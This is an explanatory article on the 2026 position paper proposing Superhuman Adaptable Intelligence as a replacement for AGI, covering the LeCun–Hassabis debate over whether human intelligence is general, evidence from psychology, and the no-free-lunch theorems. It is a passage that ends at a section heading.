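# Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the 2026 proposal to replace AGI as the goal of AI research

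## What does the paper propose, and where did it come from?

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) means artificial intelligence (AI) that can learn to outdo people at any task people perform, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAI as a research goal to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal that many AI companies and researchers name today. The paper appeared online on 27 February 2026. Yann LeCun, one of its four authors, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

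The proposal would change what researchers count as progress. Researchers aiming at AGI typically list things people can do and check how many of them a machine can do, while those aiming at SAI would give the machine a new task and measure how fast it becomes good at it. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect more from a variety of specialist systems than from a single all-round one. They say, for example, that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also be the one that folds the laundry.

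### AGI, language models and self-supervised learning

AGI has no settled meaning, though the term most often refers to AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses it to mean a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, while in OpenAI's charter it means machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

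Definitions also differ over whether they concern what a system can already do or what it can learn to do, and much of the argument about SAI depends on this distinction. An adult who has never sat in a cockpit cannot fly a plane but could probably learn to. That person would seem rather narrow if judged by present skills but broad if judged by what they could learn.

The systems most people now associate with AI are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text, mainly to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "unspecialized" might be three or four tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Engineers call such models autoregressive.

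Next-token prediction is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a model to predict some parts of the data from other parts. In ordinary supervised learning, people first have to label the examples (this photograph shows a dog, that one a cat), which costs money. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because the data already contain the answers. For example, developers can hide the last word of a sentence, have the model predict it, and correct the model using the actual word. Any text will do, so developers can train on a great deal of it. Later they refine the model in other ways. Experts write good answers for it to imitate, people rate its outputs, and software can check any programs or proofs it produces.

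LeCun had advocated self-supervised learning for many years before language models took off, but he did not expect it to succeed with text. He and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, discuss why in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the Winter/Spring issue of the journal *Daedalus*. LeCun had worked for at least ten years on predicting video. He hoped that a system that learned to do this would also learn how the world works, for example that it has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Text turned out to be much easier because there are only so many words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to produce a useful distribution over all possible next frames of a video.

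LeCun's remedy is to have the system predict an abstract representation of what comes next, leaving out the detail that nobody could predict. Astronomers similarly forecast a planet's path without knowing its weather. Such predictions could give a system a world model, which is a learned model that takes the current state of a situation and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. The system could then test a plan in simulation before acting. The paper returns to world models at the end of its argument, as part of the route its authors favor.

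### The authors and the status of the paper

Judah Goldfeder is at Columbia University, and Philippe Wyder is at Distyl, a startup in New York. The paper lists LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, the last author, under New York University. LeCun is also executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he started to build world models after twelve years at Meta. The paper ends by recommending world models, so his role at AMI Labs is a reason to examine that recommendation closely, but he was already calling for world models at Meta, so there is no reason to suspect that his opinion comes from the company.

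The paper is a position paper, which means it argues for a direction its field should take. It contains no experiments, new data or proofs, and it does not measure any system's SAI. Its figures are a map of rival definitions, a diagram of overlapping task domains and an illustration of how errors might build up in language models. Goldfeder and colleagues rely for their facts on other people's work in evolutionary biology, learning theory, psychology and machine learning. The case for SAI therefore depends on how well that work supports their conclusions, which is open to dispute in several places.

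### Five positions and how they connect

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with a diagnosis. Some people expect AI to end in mass unemployment or human subordination, others expect something near utopia, and a third camp expects a technology with large but ordinary effects. All of them talk about AGI, few of them define it, and the authors think that much of the quarrel comes from the word and not from the evidence. They then commit themselves to five numbered positions, which in substance are these:

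1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. People are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival, and they fail to notice how much lies outside that range.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are not good enough to serve as the goal of a field.
5. Researchers should aim at SAI instead, and that aim points toward self-supervised learning and world models.

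Most of the argument depends on the first position, that people are specialized. If they are, the second position follows, because people are useful and so show that intelligence can be useful without being general. Much of the fourth follows too, because many definitions of AGI use human abilities as the standard of generality, and those definitions contradict themselves if human abilities are not general.

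The third position does not need that support. Someone who believes that people are thoroughly general can still see that the published definitions of AGI disagree and conclude that the field has a problem with its vocabulary. This position is the least controversial of the five, but it also gives the least reason to adopt SAI in particular, since the obvious way to fix a vague term is to define it better.

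Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for any definition of the goal. The goal must be feasible, it must be internally consistent (what claims to be general must really be general), and progress toward it must be measurable. They argue that a definition covering every task a computer could in principle perform fails the first test, because no system with finite resources could be good at all of them. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A definition that covers fewer tasks fails the second test, because it is no longer general. If "general" has to mean "everything," no wording of AGI can pass both tests. Readers who think "general" can mean "very broad," as it does in "general practitioner," will not be persuaded.

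Between its fourth and fifth positions, the paper argues separately that specialists win. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that limited resources force trade-offs on organisms, firms and machine-learning systems, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually beat one that spreads the same resources over many. This seems a little at odds with the definition of SAI, which asks for a system that can adapt to *any* task people can do. The two are compatible because the argument is against breadth of performance, while the definition asks for breadth of learning. SAI must be able to learn any of these tasks, but the paper says explicitly that it need not master them all at once. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling even the human breadth of learning general, but a machine "able to learn any human task" is close to what some supporters of AGI have wanted all along.

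The fifth position contains two claims, one about the goal and one about the means. To get from the goal to the means, the authors argue that a system must start with strong assumptions about the world if it is to learn new tasks quickly. Self-supervised learning is a promising way to acquire this background knowledge because it works on unlabeled data, and a world model lets the system plan for a task it has never practiced. This argument is plausible, but it is much looser than the steps before it. LLMs also acquire their background knowledge through self-supervised learning, as the authors acknowledge. They therefore need further arguments against LLMs, namely that the errors of autoregressive models grow exponentially with the length of the output, and that a field in which nearly everyone builds the same kind of model explores too little. They also state that SAI does not dictate an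 architecture. A researcher could therefore adopt SAI as the goal, measure learning speed, and find that an LLM learns fastest, without contradicting the definition.

One of the five positions could therefore be wrong without making the rest wrong. If human intelligence turned out to be general in some worthwhile sense, the charge that human-centered definitions are inconsistent would fail, but the complaint that many of them are hard to measure would still apply, as would the proposal to measure speed of learning. If world models disappointed, only the second half of the last position would be weakened.

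### From "advanced machine intelligence" to SAI

LeCun's objection to the term AGI predates the paper. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, has a transcript of a talk he gave one February at the AI, Science and Society event in Paris, when he still worked at Meta. He said that he and his colleagues there disliked the term because human intelligence "is actually quite specialized," which made AGI "kind of a misnomer." They used "advanced machine intelligence" instead, or AMI, which they pronounced like the French word for friend. He also said such systems would need memory, world models learned from sensory input, and the ability to plan actions toward an objective. The paper likewise combines an objection to the name with a preference for a particular kind of machine.

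In the *Daedalus* conversation he sorts the vocabulary more carefully. AMI is the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and it need not reach the human level, since in his view even nonhuman animals are very smart and current AI does not come close to them in understanding the physical world or in planning. Human-level AI has all the capabilities of people and perhaps exceeds them in some domains. This, he says, is what people really mean by AGI, and the mistake is the hidden assumption that the human level is a general level. For the more advanced kind of machine he prefers "artificial super intelligence," on the grounds that this phrase assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence. ("Superhuman," the word that he and his co-authors settled on for SAI, does bring people back in, as the mark to beat.)

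LeCun tells Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. His objection, he says later in the conversation, is to "the word general." He therefore expects the same outcome as many of the people he criticizes, but disagrees with them about how soon it will come and whether present methods will get there. He thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scaling up current methods will not be enough.

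The quarrel became public on 15 December 2025, when Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025) released an interview with LeCun on their AI research podcast, *The Information Bottleneck*. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also co-wrote the SAI paper, which appeared ten weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun told the hosts that general intelligence does not exist, that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and that our impression of being general is an illusion. He also called those who predict AGI within a year or two delusional.

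The hosts' notes to the episode highlight a different criticism. In them, LeCun calls the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs with more synthetic data and more human schooling "complete bullshit." The title the hosts chose, "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI," still uses the term he had dismissed. His criticism of the plan is separate from his criticism of the concept, because machines built in pursuit of a muddled concept can still improve, and a plan can be bad even when its goal is clear. Both criticisms carried over into the paper, where the first four positions address the concept and the last part of the fifth addresses the plan.

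Google DeepMind was working toward AGI. In the same month its co-founder Shane Legg said on the company's podcast that a "minimal AGI," able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. On 22 December Hassabis answered LeCun on X, calling him "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Elon Musk posted in support of Hassabis the same day.

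Goldfeder and colleagues reply to both men by name in a passage on alternative views. They deny that they have confused the two ideas and hold that people fall short of both. In the press coverage that began in early March, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* presented this reply alongside the December objection, so many readers will have met SAI as a continuation of an argument about whether humans are general.

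## Is human intelligence general or specialized?

Goldfeder and colleagues defend their first position, that people are specialists, by separating two meanings of the claim that human intelligence is general. One is that an average educated adult can do many everyday things, such as planning, walking, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can learn to specialize in "any" task, since some become doctors, others plumbers or chess players.

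Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular. If generality is defined by a list of human abilities, calling humans the model of generality shows only that they have those abilities.

The proposal cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, against the claim about everyday skills. People can easily walk across a cluttered room but find it hard to play chess well, while for machines walking is hard and chess turned out to be much easier. The usual explanation is that evolution shaped movement and vision for hundreds of millions of years but never chess, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives some older examples of tasks that computers now do. People once made careers as mathematicians by filling in tables of logarithms, and science fiction writers imagined testing a robot's intelligence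 by asking it to work out an integral.

Moravec's paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven in ways that fit our evolutionary history. It is weaker evidence that humans have only a few abilities, since a person can be much better at walking than at calculus and still learn both.

The claim that people can specialize in anything is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues want from SAI, and they take it more seriously. They object that there is a low limit on how well people can adapt to tasks that didn't matter to our ancestors. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, but the best programs play far better, and it isn't very hard to write one that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun tells Manyika that if our intelligence were general,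 a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess.

According to The Decoder's report on the December podcast, LeCun said people have this weakness because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and each of those allows about 35 replies. Four moves, counting both players' moves, can therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions (35 × 35 × 35 × 35). A computer can check them all in a moment, while a grandmaster has to pick out a handful that look promising.

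Losing to a chess program is weak evidence of specialization, though, because a generalist would be expected to lose too. The paper itself later argues that a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. A decathlete loses the 100 meters to a sprinter for the same reason. Carlsen has spent his life training as a chess specialist, but his brain also has to recognize faces, speak Norwegian and get him across the street. The example does refute the idea that a person can reach the highest possible standard at anything by trying hard enough, but few people believe that.

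Goldfeder and colleagues add that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes LeCun making the same point on the podcast: we are general in all the problems we can imagine, "but there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine." This may well be true, but it is hard to test because nobody can give an example of such a problem. The examples Goldfeder and colleagues give are limits people already know about. Chess programs beat us, and bats navigate by echoes far better than we could, though some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening. Sullivan also reports the common reply from people in AI and neuroscience that humans are still generalists, especially compared with a calculator, even if they are not the best at every task.

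### The exchange with Hassabis

Hassabis made a version of that reply in a December post on X, where he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody has universal intelligence, and Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he wrote that a general system can, in principle, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines."

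A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing described it in 1936, and mathematicians believe it can carry out any possible computation. A system is Turing complete if it could do the same with unlimited memory and time. People come close to this, since anyone with enough patience can follow a Turing machine's rules with pencil and paper.

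Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. Carlsen plays imperfectly, he argued, because his memory is finite and his time for each move is limited. Hassabis was impressed that humans could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Musk said "Demis is right," which Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

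LeCun answered on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He conceded that a properly trained human brain with an infinite supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, but said it is horribly inefficient at the vast majority of computational problems. He compared it to a two-layer neural network. In theory, such a network can approximate any function as closely as desired, but for most interesting functions it would need an impractical number of units, so engineers use deeper networks. Similarly, a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper has to work out a hundred small products and add them up, which takes several minutes, while a phone can do millions of such multiplications in a second.

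LeCun and his co-authors concede a little less in the paper. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete, perhaps because they have in mind a brain without paper to write on. But they say that granting the point would change nothing, because people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

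LeCun has the stronger argument on this point. Turing completeness is too common to show general intelligence, since a home computer from 1980 has it in the same approximate sense and nobody considers that machine generally intelligent. It also concerns the ability to *run* any program, while Hassabis was claiming an ability to *learn* anything computable, which he needs evidence about learning to support. A clerk with enough paper could work through the equations of a weather forecast by hand without knowing how to discover them.

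Hassabis's point about inventing chess is evidence of that kind, and the paper has no good answer to it. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved for. But people design aircraft, so either that range is very wide or people can adapt outside it. They could reply that engineers put old abilities, such as spatial reasoning, toolmaking and language, to new use. That is probably right, but abilities with so many new uses are roughly what most people mean by general intelligence. The paper's remark about how easily a programmer can beat Carlsen also supports Hassabis's view, since the programmer is human too.

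### Counting the tasks a brain cannot do

LeCun's reply on X also contained a mathematical argument that he had used for years, including in a 2019 interview excerpted in the AI Podcast's clip *Yann LeCun*. It starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers running from each eye to the brain. Suppose for simplicity that each fiber is either on or off at a given moment. A visual task such as "is there a cat in view?" is then a Boolean function, a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of on and off fibers. LeCun asks how many of these functions there are, and how many of them a brain could compute.

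With only three fibers there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, from all off to all on. To define a task we fill in a yes or a no next to each of the eight. "Are at least two fibers on?" is one way of filling in the list and "is the first fiber on?" is another. Since each of the eight lines has two possible answers, there are 2^8 = 256 ways to fill it in, and so 256 tasks. In general, *n* fibers give 2^*n* patterns and 2^(2^*n*) tasks, a number that grows very quickly:

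| Fibers | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

With ten fibers there are already far more tasks than atoms in the observable universe, which has roughly 10^80. (In the interview LeCun gave the number of tasks for a million fibers as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. His later version has the right figure.)

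LeCun assumes that the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. A complete description of the brain's wiring then takes at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Two brains with the same description would compute the same function, so brains of this size can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different functions. This is a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. The result would hold even if each synapse needed a trillion times as many bits, because the exponent for the brain would then have 28 digits, while the exponent for the tasks has more than 300,000. LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously" specialized.

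The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the functions in the count have no pattern. Short descriptions are so much scarcer than functions that fewer than one function in 2^100 can have a description more than 100 bits shorter than its full list of answers. For practically every function LeCun counts, the only way to state the task is to write out all 2^1,000,000 answers. It is hard to see why anyone would want to learn such a task, and nothing could learn it from examples, because the answers already seen give no hint about the next one.

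LeCun knows this. He tells Manyika that any measure of complexity will class a tiny number of things as simple and almost everything else as random, and he regards the randomness as part of his point. In the 2019 interview he compares us to a physicist studying a gas, who knows its pressure and temperature but not the position of every molecule, and who calls the missing information entropy. He says there might be strong structure in how the molecules move that we are not wired to perceive. That is possible, but the count is no evidence for it, because the count would be the same if there were no hidden structure.

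The argument also applies to every possible machine. A system that takes *B* bits to describe can represent at most 2^*B* functions, so to cover every yes-or-no task on *n* inputs it needs at least 2^*n* bits, and each extra input doubles the requirement. LeCun's figure for the brain would be enough for 51 inputs, about the size of a black-and-white picture seven pixels square. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe could handle 265 inputs, enough for a picture sixteen pixels square but not one of seventeen. By this standard, a machine that met the definition of SAI would also be ridiculously specialized, as would anything else LeCun might want to compare with people. The count is a good reason to drop "all possible tasks" as a meaning of generality, but it does not show whether humans are narrow compared with other things that could exist.

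In his interview, LeCun gives a better argument that human intelligence is specialized. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibers, always in the same way. The signals would contain the same information, but those from neighboring points in the world would arrive in distant parts of the visual cortex. Since nerve cells there connect mostly to their neighbors, LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

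Scrambled vision has plenty of structure, unlike the coin-toss functions. If every unit in an artificial network's first layer receives every pixel, nothing in the design specifies which pixels are neighbors, and the network learns scrambled pictures as well as ordinary ones. Convolutional networks, the image-recognition design LeCun became known for, are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. They usually learn ordinary pictures better and scrambled ones worse. If LeCun is right about the baby, the same is true of our visual system. Nobody has done the operation, so his confidence rests on what is known of the brain's wiring, but I know of no one who thinks the scrambling would make no difference to the brain.

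### Evidence from psychology and biology

The paper contains little about research on human intelligence, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. Their best-known finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at mentally rotating shapes or remembering strings of digits. Statisticians can calculate a single factor from such scores, which they call *g*, for general intelligence. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) attribute around 40 percent of the variation in test performance to *g*. The rest comes from narrower groups of abilities and from features specific to each test. The pattern is very reliable, and a 1993 review of more than 460 data sets persuaded most of the field that *g* is real.

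*g* describes how people differ from one another, whereas the argument about AGI concerns how much people can learn at all, so *g* does not prove LeCun wrong. If everyone had identical mental abilities, *g* would disappear because there would be no differences to correlate, but people could still learn as many trades as they do now. Conversely, a box of pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, would show a strong general factor across addition, multiplication and division, even though they can do only arithmetic.

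Psychologists also disagree about what produces the pattern. In one model described by Burkart and colleagues, mental processes start out independent and strengthen one another as a child grows up, producing the correlations without any single general ability. In a reply to their article, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) give their objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

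The dispute over how evolution built the mind is closer to LeCun's claim. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are the best-known defenders of the view that the mind consists largely of special-purpose programs, or modules, for problems our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as finding a mate, avoiding poisonous food and learning a grammar. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes their comparison of the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers." One of their arguments is that a purely general problem solver would never act, because it would have to consider every conceivable action before choosing one.

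This sounds like the paper's first position, and Goldfeder and colleagues could have cited it. But Cosmides and Tooby, two of the strongest believers in a specialized mind, accept that people can improvise, and think specialization may be what makes it possible. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish between dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, and improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A desert ant that wanders far in search of food and then walks home in a straight line has the dedicated kind, while humans, they say, have both. How improvisational intelligence could have evolved is a deep puzzle to them. They suggest it came from bundling together more and more specialized programs, inside a system that keeps track of which information is only temporarily true.

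Other researchers think that Cosmides and Tooby underrate general learning. *Darwin in Mind*, a 2011 critique of evolutionary psychology, points to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple rule that predicts how animals learn to associate one event with another. After each experience, the animal corrects its expectation by a fixed fraction of its error. If a bell always comes before food and the fraction is one half, the animal's expectation of food goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.875. The same rule accounts for results with foraging honeybees, goldfish learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people drawing inferences, though nothing in it is specific to any of these tasks.

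Comparisons between species suggest something similar. Birds and primates that often invent new behavior also tend to use tools and learn from one another, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*. If their minds were made only of separate modules, there would be no particular reason to expect these abilities to rise together. A module can evolve only if the same problem keeps coming back, and invention by definition deals with new problems. According to the same work, though, some abilities, such as birdsong and memory for places, do look modular.

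Some of this disagreement comes from the word "module." Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby note in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* that different research communities use it differently, and that in early AI it meant a program organized to perform a particular function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it much more strictly, for systems such as vision that work largely in isolation from the rest of the mind. *Modularity in cognition* recounts how evolutionary psychologists then extended the term to reasoning and decision making, which Fodor had left out. Evidence against a mind full of modules in Fodor's sense is therefore not always evidence against modules in the evolutionary psychologists' sense.

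Burkart and colleagues describe intelligence as a mixture of the general and the specialized. In their model, humans and other vertebrates have primary modules, which develop more or less automatically and have fixed content, and secondary modules, which an individual builds through learning and practice until they work automatically. Reading is a secondary module. A fluent adult cannot look at a word without reading it, although writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. Carlsen's feel for a chess position is presumably another. His finished skill looks specialized, though the learning that produced it might be called general.

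### Tools, culture and what remains in dispute

People learn much of what they know from others, and Burkart and colleagues make social learning central to their account of how intelligence evolved. It saves a general learner much effort, since a child does not have to discover fire or long division alone. Writing and machines reduce the effort further by doing some of the work outside the head. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a blog post replying to LeCun, argues mainly that people build proofs, notations and instruments that take them well beyond their native abilities.

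Counting help from tools makes a large difference. Carlsen loses to a $30 gadget unless he can use a computer too. LeCun counts tools when he grants that a brain with enough paper is Turing complete, but not when he says people are bad at chess. Either choice is acceptable, but a comparison between people and AI should make the same choice for both. If a language model may run programs, the person it is compared with should be allowed to run them too.

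LeCun and Hassabis hardly differ on the main facts. Both accept that a finite system must specialize to some extent, and neither thinks that Carlsen plays perfect chess. LeCun does not deny that people invented the 747. Whether people count as "general" is a question about the word, as LeCun himself said, and no experiment will answer it. If the word means being able to do everything, nothing is general, including people. But people can learn a very wide range of tasks, including many that no ancestor ever faced. That is a meaningful sense of "general", so the paper's claim that people are not general "in any meaningful way" is too strong.

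The makeup of the human mind is a factual question, and the evidence favors a mixture of evolved specializations and broad learning. Some useful tasks have enough structure for a machine to learn them but are beyond unaided people. For example, no biologist can predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence by eye as accurately as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system. How many such tasks exist is also a factual question, but nobody knows the answer. If there are a great many, the human range is a poor target for AI even though it is wide, and LeCun would have a much better argument than the one about the optic nerve.

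## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

LeCun's count of possible tasks was about what a brain can represent. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning, to argue that no machine could be general either. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun likewise argues that "there can never be a completely general intelligence," because a learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

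The name "no free lunch" covers two main theorems. David Wolpert published one about learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one about search in 1997. The SAI paper cites the 1997 theorem, though much of the paper's argument is about learning.

### The theorems and a toy case

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, and each has the label "yes" or "no." A learner has seen that A and B are both "yes" and has to predict C and D. There are four ways to label C and D, and we assume that all four are equally likely. Here is how two possible predictions do:

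| True labels of C and D | Score for predicting "yes, yes" | Score for predicting "yes, no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes | 100% | 50% |
| yes, no | 50% | 100% |
| no, yes | 50% | 0% |
| no, no | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two predictions also average 50%. C is "yes" in two of the four rows, so any guess about C is right half the time, however the learner arrived at it. The same is true of D. The labels of A and B don't help, because all four rows are consistent with them.

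Wolpert's 1996 theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs. It gives every possible labeling of the inputs the same weight and counts errors only on inputs the learner has not seen, so memorizing doesn't help. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a compact version in which the error with *k* possible labels is always (*k* − 1)/*k*, the same as for blind guessing.

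The 1997 theorem is about searching for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function, as a chemist does when trying one mixture after another to find the best drug. The search algorithm picks a point, evaluates the function there and then picks another, never repeating a point. For any fixed number of trials and any measure of success that depends on the values found, the expected success summed over all possible functions is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that moves toward higher values will therefore find the maximum no faster, on average, than one that moves toward lower values. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains informally that an algorithm that beats blind search on some functions must do worse than blind search, on average, on the rest.

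Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, they would do just as well by keeping the one that does worst. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would do this, so scientists evidently don't expect to meet all possible problems equally often.

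### What follows for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues paraphrase the theorem as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. They use it to argue against the broadest definitions of AGI and also in favor of specialized systems, since an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem.

The paraphrase is true, but it can be shown without the theorem. For any one problem, someone could write a program that already contains the answer, and no general method would beat it on that problem. The theorem also gives specialists no advantage, because they too average 50% over all problems. It rules out doing better than chance on some problems without doing worse than chance on others.

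It therefore matters which problems a broad learner does badly on. In the toy case, a learner that sees two "yes" labels and predicts two more gets everything wrong only if both of the remaining labels are "no". A learner could in principle do well on every problem that has a pattern and correspondingly badly on problems that have none, which wouldn't matter because nobody wants those problems solved.

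Most of the problems in the average have no pattern, as was true of the visual tasks LeCun counted. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for the last thousand years. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible sequence of colors would have to think the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool, without claiming that all problems are equally likely, and considers another formula more basic. In that formula, an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of its performance on each problem times the probability of meeting that problem. An algorithm does well if its strengths are "aligned" with the problems it meets. He presumes, for example, that the thousands of person-years spent on finding short routes through many cities have produced algorithms that suit the routes people care about.

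However, he argues that it isn't enough to reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because that alone doesn't show that they favor a particular algorithm over its rival. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes him calling uniform distributions "the average case" in 1996, and responds that we should demand a reason for *any* assumption about how likely different problems are. That demand seems right, and it applies to both sides of the argument.

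*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites a proof that the no-free-lunch theorem for search holds if and only if rearranging a function's values never changes its probability. For a map of heights, this means that the real Alps would have to be no more likely than a map with the same heights scattered at random, where a 4,000-meter summit might stand one step from a lake shore. In real mountains, the ground near a summit is also high, and hill-climbing algorithms can rely on that.

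### Evidence that real problems share structure

To answer Wolpert's objection, critics of the no-free-lunch argument have to show that real problems have something in common and that existing learners suit it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues try to show both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). All four were at New York University, where LeCun teaches.

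Their main tool is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million 1s in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file plus the size of its decompression program gives an upper limit.

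Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, but only to 836.7 megabytes after shuffling its contents. They compressed a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, and to 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. If the reviews had been uniformly random data, the probability of compressing them this far would have been below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

Testing whether a learner designed for one kind of data can cope with another is more informative than showing that Amazon reviews are not random, which few people doubted. The team took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting images. Such networks assume that neighboring pixels are related, but the position of the pixels in these images had no meaning. The networks still predicted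 well, and a mathematical bound based on the simplicity of what they had learned accounted for most of their performance. The mismatch between design and data may well have made them somewhat less accurate, but it did not prevent them from learning.

The team also gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, number sequences produced by formulas of varying length, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias toward simple sequences. The team then had the earlier GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 symbols and measured the length of the block that each one repeated. The average was 98.36 for random sequences, between 46 and 61 for trained models, and about 98.00 for untrained models, whose settings were still random. Goldblum and colleagues emphasize that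 even untrained models are biased toward simplicity. That bias is statistically reliable but tiny in these long sequences, so nearly all of the trained models' bias came from training on text.

A program, rather than a person, could choose the right learner for each problem. The team calculates that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there is a 99% probability that the winner's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. (Their formula actually gives 2.4.) The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so having many candidates does little harm.

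They also combined two image-recognition networks, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, ViT-B/16. The CIFAR collections are small and ImageNet is large:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two collections and scores three points lower on the third. However, it has to contain both networks, so it is broad because someone trained two specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues could cite this experiment in support of their own argument.

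Goldblum and colleagues admit that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data are like, and they call several of their experiments proofs of concept. Their evidence is good that very different datasets share enough structure for one kind of learner to do well on all of them, but they do not show that a single trained system can do so without losing accuracy on each.

### Dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks

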